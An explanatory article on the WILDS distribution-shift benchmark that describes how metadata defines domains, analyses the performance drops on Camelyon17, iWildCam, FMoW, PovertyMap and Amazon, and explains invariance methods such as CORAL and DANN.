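# Metadata-defined domains in the WILDS benchmark and how invariance methods performed on them

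## What is WILDS, and how does metadata define a domain in it?

WILDS is a collection of ten datasets for testing how machine-learning models perform on data that differ systematically from their training data, a mismatch called distribution shift. In one dataset, a model learns to name animals in photos from 243 automatic wildlife cameras and is tested on photos from 48 others. Each example in WILDS comes with metadata, meaning recorded facts other than the input and the correct answer, such as the camera, the hospital or the author. A domain is a group of examples that share a metadata value and are treated as one data distribution.

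### Origins and selection criteria

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues introduced the benchmark with seven datasets in *WILDS* (December 2020) and extended it to ten the following year. The two lead authors, Pang Wei Koh and Shiori Sagawa, were at Stanford University. The slides of the project's conference talk, *A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts* (David, Kundaje and colleagues), list eight other institutions, including Microsoft Research, the French agricultural institute INRAE and the biotechnology company Recursion. The institutions are so varied because the machine-learning researchers went to ecologists, pathologists and others who already had data with a distribution shift, and repackaged those data in a common format. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (December 2021), Sagawa, Koh and colleagues added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the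 datasets. They did not change the labelled data or the scoring rules, so results from before and after the update are comparable.

Most tests of robustness to distribution shift before WILDS used shifts that researchers had manufactured. Colored MNIST recolours handwritten digits, and Waterbirds swaps the backgrounds behind photographed birds. In PACS, a model can be trained on cartoons and other stylized pictures and then tested on photographs. Koh and colleagues considered these tests useful for developing methods, since the experimenter controls the shift, but objected that robustness to one kind of shift often fails to carry over to another. They cited models that cope with artificially corrupted images but not with a change of dataset, and a method that helped on a standard vision dataset but consistently hurt on satellite images. They also thought many of the splits were implausible.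 For example, someone building a pedestrian detector for use at night would not train it only on daytime photos.

A dataset had to meet three criteria to enter WILDS. First, standard models had to perform much worse under the shift than without it. Second, the task, metric and data split had to match a real application, and the team chose them with experts in each field. Third, the training data had to offer "potential leverage", something that a better method could exploit, because Koh and colleagues reasoned that "it is unreasonable to expect a model to generalize to arbitrary distribution shifts". They therefore required training data from several domains, with the domain of every example recorded. A method could then use the domain labels to learn models that "do not rely on domain-specific features".

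The team could check the first two criteria before release by measuring the drop in accuracy and asking a pathologist whether hospitals want to use models trained elsewhere. The third was an assumption, because no one could confirm in advance that labels for three hospitals contain enough information to prepare a model for another.

The first criterion also makes WILDS a selective sample of real shifts. Koh and colleagues left out BDD100K, a driving dataset, because changes of weather, time and place barely affected the classifier they trained. They also left out records of New York police stops. Precision differed widely between racial groups and boroughs, but training only on the worst-scoring group changed that group's precision by less than 0.005, so the shift was not the cause. They kept datasets on which standard training was already known to do badly. If anything, that selection should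 favour alternatives to standard training, since every dataset left them room to improve on it.

### Domains as distributions

The formal setting is short. Each example is a triple $(x, y, d)$: an input $x$, a correct answer $y$ and a domain $d$ from a set $\mathcal{D}$ of all domains. Each domain has its own distribution $P_d$, and every example drawn from $P_d$ carries the label $d$. Training and test data are both mixtures of these distributions, with different weights:

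$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_{d \in \mathcal{D}} q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_{d \in \mathcal{D}} q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

The weights in each mixture are non-negative and add up to one. The training domains $\mathcal{D}^{\text{train}}$ are those with $q_d^{\text{train}} > 0$, and the test domains $\mathcal{D}^{\text{test}}$ are those with $q_d^{\text{test}} > 0$. The training and test distributions differ only in these weights. The definition doesn't limit how much the $P_d$ may differ from one another, so it doesn't guarantee that an unseen hospital resembles the ones in training.

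The standard way to train a model ignores $d$ altogether. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), or ordinary training, picks the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over all $n$ training examples:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's prediction and $\ell$ measures how wrong it is. Because the sum runs over examples, each domain counts in proportion to its size. In the wildlife dataset, the largest camera location has 8,494 photos and the median location has 194, so under ERM the largest would count about 44 times as much as the median.

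Invariance methods address a weakness of this objective, which the wildlife cameras illustrate. A camera trap is fixed in one spot, so its photos share a background, and the same few species tend to walk past. Suppose one camera faces a fallen log and most of its photos show a great curassow, a large ground-dwelling bird. A model can lower its average loss by linking the log to the curassow. The log is then a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the label in the training domains but not in new ones. Ordinary training on the pooled photos does little to favour the bird's shape over the log, since both predict the label. The camera labels help distinguish them, because the bird's shape goes with "curassow" wherever the species appears, while the log does so at only one camera. An invariance method uses domain labels to favour features or predictors that work the same way in every domain,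 usually by adding a penalty to the average loss. Koh and colleagues expected that methods with access to the camera labels could learn to separate features peculiar to a location from those that identify an animal.

### Three settings and ten datasets

The type of shift depends on how the training and test domains overlap. In domain generalization, they do not overlap ($\mathcal{D}^{\text{train}} \cap \mathcal{D}^{\text{test}} = \emptyset$). For example, in Camelyon17, a dataset of microscope images of lymph-node tissue, the model is trained to detect tumours on slides from three hospitals and tested on slides from a different hospital.

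In subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training ($\mathcal{D}^{\text{test}} \subseteq \mathcal{D}^{\text{train}}$), but in a different proportion, and a model's score is its performance on the worst group. One example is CivilComments, a set of online comments. The worst-group score can reveal that a classifier of toxic comments does well on average but misjudges harmless comments that mention, say, a religious minority.

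Several datasets are hybrids, in which the test domains are new in one respect and familiar in another. FMoW (Functional Map of the World) contains satellite images of buildings and land. Models train on images from before 2013 and are tested on images from 2016 onwards, but all five world regions appear in both the training and test data. The score is accuracy in the region where the model does worst.

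The table lists all ten datasets, with the domain counts that Sagawa and colleagues give.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Domain | Number of domains | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | animal species in a photo | camera trap | 323 | domain generalization |
| Camelyon17 | tumour in a tissue image | hospital | 5 | domain generalization |
| RxRx1 | genetic treatment of cells | experimental batch | 51 | domain generalization |
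| OGB-MolPCBA | laboratory test results for a molecule | molecular scaffold (structural family) | 120,084 | domain generalization |
| GlobalWheat | position of wheat heads in a photo | imaging session | 47 | domain generalization |
| CivilComments | toxicity of a comment | demographic identity mentioned | 16 | subpopulation shift |
| FMoW | building or land use | year and region | 16 × 5 | hybrid |
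| PovertyMap | asset wealth of a village | country and urban/rural | 23 × 2 | hybrid |
| Amazon | star rating of a review | reviewer | 3,920 | hybrid |
| Py150 | next token of program code | code repository | 8,421 | hybrid |

The sections that follow concentrate on Camelyon17, iWildCam, FMoW, PovertyMap and Amazon.

### From a metadata column to a domain label

The WILDS Python package converts metadata to domains in two lines of code. Each batch of training data contains the inputs, the labels and a table of metadata with one column per recorded fact. In the WILDS documentation's iWildCam example, the user writes `CombinatorialGrouper(dataset, ['location'])`, which creates a Grouper object tied to the location column. Calling `grouper.metadata_to_group(metadata)` then returns a group number for each photo, which serves as the domain label $d$. A user can also name several columns. According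 to the documentation of MillionTrees, a separate library with its own `CombinatorialGrouper` class, every combination of values then forms its own group, so sixteen years and five regions would make 80 domains.

Domain labels also affect which examples a model trains on. The package's standard loader shuffles all the training data together, as ERM requires. Its group loader first draws a few domains and then draws a fixed number of examples from each. By default, every domain is equally likely to be drawn, so small domains get more weight than they would with the standard loader. A method that uses the group loader therefore differs from ERM in both its penalty and its training mixture.

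The designers of WILDS had to choose which metadata column would define the domains in each dataset. Camelyon17 records the slide as well as the hospital, so its 50 slides could have been the domains. Each Amazon review has a product, a category and a date as well as an author. Koh and colleagues tried splitting Amazon reviews by category and by time, and Yelp reviews by user and by time, but many of these shifts caused only modest drops in performance. Splitting Amazon reviews by reviewer caused a larger drop, and they included that split in the benchmark. The domains in WILDS therefore come from splits that the designers judged realistic and that also lowered the performance of standard models. These splits do not necessarily separate the data by what causes the errors.

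The domains used for scoring can also differ from those used in training. FMoW has 80 combinations of year and region, but Koh and colleagues used only the year as the domain when they trained invariance methods on it. For PovertyMap they used only the country. In discussing CivilComments, they acknowledged that such methods depend heavily on the choice of groups and called for work on the effect of different choices. In one check on that dataset, however, a method that targets the worst-performing group did about as well with 512 fine-grained domains as with coarser ones.

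### Measuring a performance drop

Out-of-distribution (OOD) performance is the score on the shifted test data, and in-distribution (ID) performance is the score on data like the training data. Comparing the two shows how much the shift lowers the score, but there is more than one way to measure ID performance.

In the usual train-to-train comparison, one trains a model on $P^{\text{train}}$ and subtracts its score on $P^{\text{test}}$ from its score on held-out examples from $P^{\text{train}}$. This requires training only one model, but the two scores come from different test examples, which may not be equally difficult. Koh and colleagues use wheat as an example. Individual heads are harder to pick out in dense fields, so if the test countries plant more densely, scores there will be lower even for a model trained on those fields. Part of the train-to-train gap would then come from the difficulty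 of the test examples rather than from the shift.

A mixed-to-test comparison avoids this by holding the test examples fixed and changing the training data. Write $S(A \to B)$ for the score of a model trained on $A$ and evaluated on $B$. The two gaps are

$$\text{train-to-train:} \quad S(P^{\text{train}} \to P^{\text{train}}) - S(P^{\text{train}} \to P^{\text{test}})$$

$$\text{mixed-to-test:} \quad S(\text{mixture} \to P^{\text{test}}) - S(P^{\text{train}} \to P^{\text{test}})$$

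where the mixture contains data from both distributions. In the second line any intrinsic difficulty of the test examples weighs on both terms. What is left reflects whether the model had training data from the test domains, which is the effect of interest.

The two methods give quite different gaps on Camelyon17. Koh and colleagues found that ordinary training reached 93.2% accuracy on held-out images from the training hospitals and 70.3% on the test hospital, a train-to-train gap of 22.9 points. They then moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set and scored models on the other nine. Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, a gap of 11.9 points. Results varied a lot between the ten training runs, which used different random seeds, but the reported spreads imply a standard error of a little under four points on the 11.9-point gap, so the shift clearly does harm. The other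 11 points are harder to explain. The test hospital's images may be inherently harder to classify, or one slide may be too little for a model to learn what that hospital's tissue looks like.

The cleanest design would train entirely on the test distribution, but none of the datasets has enough test data for that. Koh and colleagues used mixed-to-test for the headline gaps on FMoW and PovertyMap. They reasonably settled for train-to-train on iWildCam because they had assigned cameras to training and test at random, so neither set should be harder on average. The headline gap on Amazon is the difference between average accuracy and accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. Some of that gap may exist because some people's reviews reveal little about the stars they gave.

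The choice of validation data also matters. For most datasets, WILDS supplies an OOD validation set, labelled data from domains outside both the training and test sets, such as another hospital in Camelyon17. Koh and colleagues used it to choose training settings and when to stop training, for ERM and the other methods, so even ERM uses the metadata slightly. On most datasets, using ID validation data instead made little difference. On Camelyon17, it raised accuracy at the training hospitals from 93.2% to 98.7% and lowered it at the test hospital from 70.3% to 65.8%, so the train-to-train gap grew from 22.9 to 32.9 points with the same training data and objective.

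## What differs between hospitals, cameras, countries, years and users in these datasets?

Data can differ between hospitals, cameras or customers in several ways. The inputs can look different without their labels changing, as when two laboratories stain tissue in different shades. This is a difference in $P_d(x)$. The labels can occur in different proportions, as when impala walk past some cameras and never past others. This is a difference in $P_d(y)$, called label shift. The same input can also have different labels, as when two customers describe a product in similar words but give it different numbers of stars. This is a difference in $P_d(y \mid x)$, and it is the hardest kind for a method that learns one rule for all domains, because no single function of $x$ is then best everywhere. Most of the datasets contain more than one kind of difference.

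### Camelyon17: a new hospital

The Camelyon17 images are digital slides of lymph nodes from breast-cancer patients at five hospitals in the Netherlands. A single slide can be several gigabytes, so Koh and colleagues cut the slides into patches of 96 × 96 pixels. A patch counts as tumour if its central 32 × 32 region contains at least one pixel that a pathologist marked as tumour. Only 50 of the 1,000 slides in the original collection have such markings, ten from each hospital. The 302,436 training patches therefore come from 30 slides at three hospitals. The 34,904 patches in the OOD validation set come from a fourth hospital, and the 85,054 test patches come from a fifth.

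About 95% of the patches in a real slide contain no tumour, according to Sagawa and colleagues. Koh and colleagues kept nearly all the tumour patches and randomly sampled an equal number of normal patches for each hospital and split. Models are scored on accuracy, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The balancing also removes label shift between hospitals, so most of the remaining difference is in appearance. This difference can come from the stain, the scanner or the patients, who may be older or sicker at one hospital than at another. Koh and colleagues cite Tellez and colleagues (2019), who identified staining as the main source of variation in similar data. Of the five datasets, Camelyon17 comes closest to having domains that differ only in how the inputs look.

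Ordinary training scored 93.2% at the training hospitals, 84.9% at the validation hospital and 70.3% at the test hospital. Both the validation and test hospitals were new to the models. The benchmark's designers widened the gap between these two by choosing the hospital with the most distinctive-looking patches as the test hospital and by stopping training when validation accuracy peaked, which raises the validation score. The 22.9-point drop from the training hospitals to the test hospital therefore reflects a move to an unusually different hospital, and one test hospital isn't enough to estimate the average drop.

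Another reason the 93.2% is inflated is that the held-out patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches. Neighbouring patches start only 32 pixels apart, so they share two thirds of their area, and a model can be evaluated on a held-out patch after training on much of the tissue around it. Koh and colleagues did not provide an ID test set for this dataset because in practice nobody has labels for only a random sample of a slide's patches. Part of the drop may therefore come from moving to new slides, which would happen even within one hospital. This is another possible explanation for the 11 points left unexplained in the previous section, since the mixed-to-test comparison scored models on nine slides they had not trained on. The one slide from the test hospital that they had trained on held only about 6% of that hospital's patches.

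Results at the test hospital also depend heavily on the random seed. Over ten runs that differed only in seed, the standard deviation was 6.4 points there and 3.1 at the validation hospital. Some runs did well at both, but Koh and colleagues found no reliable way to identify them using only the training and validation data. Because of this variability, the WILDS documentation advises against developing methods on Camelyon17 alone, although it is among the fastest of the datasets to train on.

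### iWildCam: a new camera

iWildCam contains 203,029 photos that heat- or motion-triggered cameras took for the Wildlife Conservation Society in several countries. The model has to choose among 182 classes. One of them is "empty", and it accounts for about a third of the photos, because cameras often fire when no animal is in view. The training set has 129,809 photos from 243 cameras, the OOD validation set has 14,961 from another 32, and the test set has 42,791 from another 48. For the ID test, Koh and colleagues set aside 8,154 photos that the training cameras took on other days, and they kept all photos from one burst in the same split. This makes it a cleaner test than the one in Camelyon17, where training and held-out patches can overlap.

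Cameras differ in lighting, colour, angle, vegetation and background, and also in which animals pass by. Appearance and label frequencies therefore change together, and Koh and colleagues suspect that models learn to associate particular species with particular locations. The number of photos per camera also varies widely, and some cameras took only one. One photo is not enough to estimate the usual mix of animals at a location or how features vary there.

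The main metric is macro F1. For each class $c$, the F1 score combines the two ways of being wrong about that class:

$$F_1(c) = \frac{2\,TP_c}{2\,TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}$$

Here $TP_c$ counts the photos of $c$ that the model labels correctly, $FP_c$ the photos of other classes that it labels $c$, and $FN_c$ the photos of $c$ that it misses. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of these scores over the classes, so a rare cat species counts as much as the "empty" class with its thousands of frames. Koh and colleagues chose it because rare and endangered species matter most to the ecologists who use these models.

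With ordinary training, macro F1 fell from 47.0 on the familiar cameras to 31.0 on the new ones, while accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. The model still classifies most photos at a new location correctly, and the decline is concentrated in classes with few photos.

The exact size of the 16-point drop is uncertain because macro F1 averages over the classes present in a split. Different cameras record different species, so the ID and OOD scores average over different sets of classes. The two sets of new cameras show how much this can matter. Accuracy was lower on the validation cameras than on the test cameras (62.7% against 71.6%), but macro F1 was higher (37.4 against 31.0). Koh and colleagues had assigned cameras to the two sets at random, so this reversal is due to chance. They attribute the difference in accuracy partly to a smaller share of empty photos among the validation cameras.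 The reported standard deviation of 1.3 points on the test score covers only variation between random seeds, not between sets of cameras. They still expected a gap this large to remain in a comparison with models trained entirely on photos from the test cameras, but they did not run that comparison.

A simple imbalance between common and rare species does not seem to be the main problem. When Koh and colleagues weighted every class equally in training, macro F1 on the new cameras fell to 26.2. However, equal weights do not stop the model from learning the background instead of the animal when a species appears at only a few cameras.

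Some errors are unrelated to the shift between cameras. For example, some ecologists label every photo in a burst with the same species, including frames taken after the animal has left. These wrong labels limit the achievable score on both old and new cameras.

### FMoW: later years, and one region in particular

The task in FMoW is to classify the building or land use in a satellite image into one of 62 categories, such as road bridge or shopping mall. The labelled splits contain 141,696 images in total, the figure given by Sagawa and colleagues. The 523,846 images listed in Koh and colleagues' overview are the full source collection. The training set has 76,863 images from 2002 up to 2013, the OOD validation set has 19,915 from 2013 up to 2016, and the OOD test set has 22,108 from 2016 onwards. Training and test images never show the same place, so even the ID test set, with images from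 before 2013, covers new locations.

With ordinary training, average accuracy fell from 59.7% on images from the training years to 53.0% on later ones, and was 48.1% on images from 2017, the year furthest from the training data. Accuracy varied much more across regions than across years, and the official score is the accuracy in the lowest-scoring region.

| Region | Before 2013 (ID) | From 2016 (OOD) | Change |
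|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% | −36.8 |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% | −10.8 |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% | −5.7 |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% | −3.5 |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% | −2.8 |

On images from the training years, Africa is one of the two regions where the model does best, so a check for regional bias on held-out data from before 2013 would have found no problem there. The disparity appears only on images from later years, when Africa becomes the worst region and therefore determines the official score.

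To test whether later images are simply harder, Koh and colleagues replaced half of the training images with images from 2013 onwards, keeping the total the same. Accuracy in the worst region of the test set rose from 32.3% to 48.6%, and average accuracy rose from 53.0% to 57.4%. Average accuracy on the earlier images fell by less than a point, so one model can fit both periods reasonably well. The 16.3-point difference in the worst region is the main performance gap for FMoW, and it is good evidence that most of the African drop comes from a lack of recent training data. However, the model with recent data still scored almost nine points lower in its worst region than on average, so replacing half of the training set with newer images did not remove all of the difficulty.

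The cause of Africa's large drop in performance is unclear. Africa has few training images, but so does Oceania, which remained the best region after 2016 despite losing almost 11 points. A new satellite sensor, WorldView-3, came into use in 2014, but Koh and colleagues saw a gradual decline over the years rather than a sudden break. They suggest label shift as a partial cause, since African images contain far fewer recreational facilities and many more single-unit homes than images from elsewhere. However, the model performed well on African images from before 2013, so label shift could explain the drop only if the mix of buildings in African images changed over time. Koh and colleagues found no large change of that kind in the dataset as a whole, but Africa contributes so few images that a change there could easily go unnoticed. They also hypothesize that Africa itself changed more than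 other regions between 2002 and 2018.

### PovertyMap: a new country

Household surveys are expensive, and most African countries go at least four years between national surveys of consumption or wealth. PovertyMap tests whether a model can estimate wealth from satellite images where survey data is missing. It covers 19,669 villages and urban areas in 23 African countries between 2009 and 2016. Each image has seven channels from the Landsat satellite and an eighth for nighttime light. The target is an index of asset wealth, which sums survey answers about what households own, weighted to capture as much of the variation between households as possible.

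Because the dataset is small, Koh and colleagues split its countries at random in five different ways, called folds. In each fold, a model trains on about 10,000 images from 13 or 14 countries. Two other groups of four or five countries each are used, one for validation and one for testing.

Countries differ in wealth, with average index values from −0.4 to +0.8. The visible signs of wealth may also differ between countries. In Kenya and Uganda, researchers have used metal roofs to identify wealthier households and thatched roofs to identify poorer ones, but Koh and colleagues point out that elsewhere a metal roof might be a sign of poverty. Green fields are similarly ambiguous, because the health of crops depends on the climate and on what farmers plant as well as on the farmers' wealth. These would be differences in $P_d(y \mid x)$, so no single rule could predict wealth accurately in every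 country from the roof or the field alone.

Koh and colleagues offer the roof example only as a possibility, though, and do not name a country where the relation reverses. Elsewhere in the same discussion, they list roof type among the reliable indicators of wealth that a better method could exploit. Whether a method should ignore roofs or rely on them is therefore an open empirical question, and the answer may differ between pairs of countries.

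The metric is the Pearson correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth, which is 1 for a perfect linear relation and 0 for none. Koh and colleagues compute it separately for urban and rural places and take the lower of the two. Average wealth is above zero in the urban areas of all 23 countries and below zero in the rural areas of most, so a model that only distinguishes urban from rural places already achieves a substantial overall correlation. That distinction doesn't help it predict differences in wealth among rural places.

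The overall correlation fell only slightly in new countries, from 0.82 to 0.78, while the lower of the urban and rural correlations fell from 0.57 to 0.45. As in FMoW, the change of domain mostly lowers performance within a subgroup, usually the rural one. In the mixed-to-test comparison, Koh and colleagues trained on the same number of images but drew them from all the countries. The lower correlation then reached 0.60, which gives the headline gap of 0.15. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about 20% of the variance in wealth within the group, and one of 0.60 accounts for 36%.

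Some of this gap may come from models memorizing places, since nearby villages tend to be similarly wealthy and their images can overlap. Yeh and colleagues (2020), who assembled the original data, kept overlapping images in the same ID split and reported a much smaller drop for new countries. Koh and colleagues split the ID data at random, arguing that when more labels from a country are available, it is legitimate to predict a village's wealth from nearby villages. That is reasonable for an agency that wants to know how much a local survey would improve predictions. But for a study of features that carry over between countries, the resulting gap overstates how much a better training method could help.

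Rural scores are low for other reasons as well. To protect privacy, the survey organizers shift the recorded location of a village by up to 10 km, compared with up to 2 km in towns, so the image may be poorly centred on the surveyed households. Night-time light is also uniformly faint in much of the countryside, though it still helps prediction there. When Koh and colleagues removed the night-light channel, the correlation in new countries fell by 0.04 overall and by 0.06 in rural areas.

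Unlike the standard deviations for the other datasets, the 0.06 reported with the PovertyMap scores measures variation between folds, with one training run in each. Some groups of countries are harder to predict than others, so two methods' spreads can overlap even if one method scores higher in every fold.

### Amazon: a new reviewer, or just a difficult one?

For Amazon, the model reads a product review and predicts its rating from one to five stars. The training set has 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people, and the validation and test sets each have 100,050 reviews by another 1,334. The main text of Koh and colleagues gives 5,008 training reviewers, but that must be a mistake, because it would mean an average of 49 training reviews per person and their appendix states a minimum of 75. Every reviewer has at least 150 reviews after filtering, so they are not typical customers.

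Reviewers differ in what they write about and in how they assign star ratings. One reviewer in the dataset complains that the colour of a pair of shoes "fades very quickly" but gives five stars. Another says a product is easy to install but tilts forward a little, and gives four. A model given only the text cannot account for how generously a new reviewer rates. Better features cannot fully solve this, although a few earlier ratings by the same person might. Koh and colleagues therefore mention adapting predictions to each user as one possible approach.

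The score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, so about a tenth of reviewers have lower accuracy. With ordinary training, the score was 53.8%, while average accuracy was 71.9%. Several effects contribute to this 18.1-point gap, and the arrival of new reviewers accounts for a small part of it.

Some of the variation in accuracy between reviewers is due to chance. Each test reviewer has exactly 75 reviews, so even if the model had the same 71.9% probability of being right for everyone, some reviewers would score lower than others. Koh and colleagues calculated that the 10th percentile would then be 65.4%. Chance therefore explains about 6.5 points of the 18.1-point gap between the average and the 10th percentile, and the other 11.6 reflect real differences between reviewers. Accuracy for individual reviewers ranged from 12% to 100%.

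The real differences in accuracy are nearly as large among reviewers whose other reviews were in the training set. Their average accuracy was 74.7% and their 10th percentile was 57.3%, a gap of 17.4 points. For new reviewers, the average was 2.8 points lower and the 10th percentile was 3.5 points lower. Most of the Amazon gap therefore exists because some people are hard to predict, whether or not the model has trained on their reviews. Koh and colleagues could not test how intrinsically uninformative these people's reviews are, because no reviewer wrote enough to train a separate model.

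The score is also coarse, because with 75 reviews per person, accuracy moves in steps of 1.33 points. The 53.8% is an average of three runs, and it matches two runs with 40 correct answers out of 75 and one with 41. A one-point difference between two training methods is therefore less than one review by the person at the 10th percentile, and the whole drop in accuracy from new reviewers is fewer than three reviews.

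Koh and colleagues also examined Yelp reviews but left them out of the benchmark. Average accuracy on Yelp was 71.5% and the 10th percentile across reviewers was 56.0%, a gap almost as wide as Amazon's. But each reviewer had only 25 test reviews, and chance alone would have put the 10th percentile at 60.1%. The actual figure was about four points lower, which is equivalent to one review per reviewer.

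### Training domains and scored groups

An invariance method can only compare the groups that its domain labels define. In several datasets, those groups differ from the ones that determine the score. The table lists the fields that Koh and colleagues used for domain labels and for scoring, and how they chose the test domains.

| Dataset | Domain in training | Training domains | Test domains | Groups in the score |
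|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | hospital | 3 | the most visually distinct hospital | none; average over patches |
| iWildCam | camera | 243 | random cameras | animal classes, equally weighted |
| FMoW | year | 11 | the latest years | world regions, worst of five |
| PovertyMap | country | 13–14 | random countries, in five folds | urban and rural, lower of the two |
| Amazon | reviewer | 1,252 | random reviewers | reviewers, 10th percentile |

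The mismatch is clearest in FMoW. A method that receives only the year can make a model behave similarly in 2005 and 2010, but its penalty has no information about which images come from Africa. Using region as the domain might not have solved this. Africa was among the easiest regions on images from the training years, so comparing regions within those years would probably not have revealed the problem. Methods that give more weight to the worst-scoring group would have given it to Europe or Asia instead. To anticipate the problem, a method would need to detect a trend within African images over time, which requires both year and region, and enough African images from each year.

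In PovertyMap, invariance across countries could favour the wrong signal. The difference between town and countryside predicts wealth almost everywhere, so it is about as stable a signal as the data contain. But a model that relied on it would gain nothing on the official score, which depends on how well the model ranks rural villages against one another. The features that help with that, such as roofs and crops, may relate to wealth differently in different countries.

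The datasets also differ in how their test domains relate to their training domains. iWildCam cameras and Amazon reviewers are random draws from one pool, so a pattern that holds across hundreds of them has a good chance of holding for a new one. PovertyMap countries are also drawn at random, but there are only 13 or 14 to learn from. FMoW models must extrapolate to years later than any in the training set. Camelyon17 models train on three hospitals and are tested on another that the designers selected because it looked different, and a feature can easily be consistent across three hospitals by coincidence.

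## How do invariance methods use the domain labels?

Invariance methods need domain labels only during training. The finished model takes an ordinary input, such as a photo or a review, without a label for the camera or reviewer it came from. During training, the methods use the labels to split each batch by domain, compute some quantity for each domain, and adjust the model so that the results agree. CORAL and DANN compare the distributions of the model's features. IRM compares the best predictor in each domain. Fish compares gradients, the directions in which each domain's data would move the parameters. Group DRO compares losses, though strictly speaking it isn't an invariance method.

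Most of these methods minimize an objective of the form

$$\sum_{d} R_d(\theta) + \lambda\,\Omega(\theta)$$

where $R_d(\theta)$ is the average loss on domain $d$, $\Omega$ is a penalty for disagreement between domains, and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. With $\lambda = 0$, this is ordinary training with every domain counted equally.

A small invented example helps to tell the methods apart. Suppose a model predicts the wealth $y$ of a village from one feature $z$, the share of metal roofs, in two countries. The feature is standardized, so in both countries it has the same distribution, with mean 0 and second moment (average square) 1. But each unit of $z$ goes with 1.2 units of wealth in country A and 0.8 in country B. If the model predicts $wz$, its squared loss in a country with slope $a_d$ is

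$$R_d(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[(wz - y)^2\big] = (w - a_d)^2 + \sigma^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variation in wealth unrelated to roofs. It is the same in both countries and no choice of $w$ can reduce it, so the figures below leave it out. Ordinary training on equal amounts of data from both countries gives $w = 1$, with a loss of 0.04 in each.

### CORAL: matching means and covariances

A neural network that classifies images has a feature extractor, which turns the image into a list of $p$ numbers, and a final linear layer, which turns those numbers into a prediction. CORAL (correlation alignment) penalizes differences between domains in the features. For each domain in a batch, the training code runs the inputs through the feature extractor and computes their mean vector $\mu_d$ and covariance matrix $C_d$. The covariance matrix records how widely each feature varies and which features rise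 and fall together. Apart from scaling constants, the penalty in the version that Koh and colleagues used is the sum over pairs of domains

$$\Omega_{\text{CORAL}} = \sum_{i<j} \Big( \lVert \mu_i - \mu_j \rVert^2 + \lVert C_i - C_j \rVert_F^2 \Big)$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ adds up the squares of all entries in a matrix.

Suppose one feature in a camera-trap model measures how green the scene is, and it averages 0.8 at a forest camera and 0.2 at a savannah camera. The difference in means adds $0.6^2 = 0.36$ to the penalty whenever a batch contains images from both cameras. A feature that responds to the outline of a bird adds little if both cameras photograph birds about equally often. Training therefore favours the outline feature, unless greenness reduces the prediction loss by more than it adds to the penalty.

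The formula doesn't use the labels $y$ because *Deep CORAL* (Sun and Saenko, 2016) introduced the method for unsupervised domain adaptation, where the training data include labelled examples from one domain, the source, and unlabelled examples from the target, the domain where the model will be used. The penalty compared the two domains' covariances but not their means. Sun and Saenko tested it on Office, a dataset of 31 kinds of office objects in three image domains, which gives six source–target pairs. Average accuracy on the target rose from 70.1% without adaptation to 72.1%. The penalty did change the features. In the pair they examined more closely, the distance between the covariances grew over 100 times larger without it.

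In domain generalization, the training data includes none from the target domain, so CORAL can match the three training hospitals in Camelyon17 to one another but not to the test hospital. Using CORAL here therefore means assuming that a feature extractor whose outputs match across the training domains will also produce matching outputs in a new one. This assumption is much stronger than the one Sun and Saenko needed, because their penalty measured the mismatch with the target directly.

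A network can also lower the penalty without discarding domain-specific information. If it halves every feature, the mean term falls to a quarter and the covariance term to a sixteenth, and the final layer can restore the old predictions by doubling its weights. Sun and Saenko describe a more extreme case, in which the network maps every input to the same point and the penalty is zero. The prediction loss prevents this, because a classifier can't distinguish inputs with identical features. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges that CORAL captures only second-order statistics, so two distributions with different shapes can count as aligned.

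In the roof example, CORAL has no effect. The feature has the same mean and variance in both countries, so the penalty is zero, even though roofs relate to wealth differently in each.

### DANN: a domain classifier with a reversed gradient

Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) measure the mismatch with a second classifier instead of a fixed formula. This domain classifier receives the features and tries to identify the domain. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, train it together with the feature extractor and the usual label predictor. For each batch, the network computes the features, predicts the labels of the labelled examples, and predicts the domain of every example. This gives a label loss $L_{\text{label}}$ and a domain loss $L_{\text{dom}}$. With learning rate $\eta$, the parameters of the feature extractor ($\theta_f$),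 label predictor ($\theta_y$) and domain classifier ($\theta_c$) then change as follows:

$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{label}}}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_{\text{dom}}}{\partial \theta_f}\right), \qquad \theta_y \leftarrow \theta_y - \eta \frac{\partial L_{\text{label}}}{\partial \theta_y}, \qquad \theta_c \leftarrow \theta_c - \eta\lambda \frac{\partial L_{\text{dom}}}{\partial \theta_c}$$

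Because of the minus sign inside the first bracket, the feature extractor's update makes the domains harder to tell apart, while the domain classifier's update makes it better at telling them apart. If greenness identifies the camera, the domain classifier learns to use it, and the feature extractor is then trained to remove it. To implement this in standard software, Ganin and colleagues place a gradient reversal layer between the features and the domain classifier. The layer passes the features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back. An earlier paper on the idea, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), uses a factor of $-\lambda$, so the penalty weight scales the reversed gradient that reaches the feature extractor without changing the domain classifier's learning rate.

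The domain classifier's error rate $\varepsilon$ gives a rough distance between two domains, $2(1 - 2\varepsilon)$. The distance is 2 when the classifier is always right and 0 when it does no better than chance. A distance of 0 can mean that the features match, or only that the classifier is too weak to find the difference. The classifier can detect differences in the shape of the feature distributions that CORAL misses, but training has to balance two opposing updates, and Sun and Saenko considered CORAL, their own loss, much simpler to optimize.

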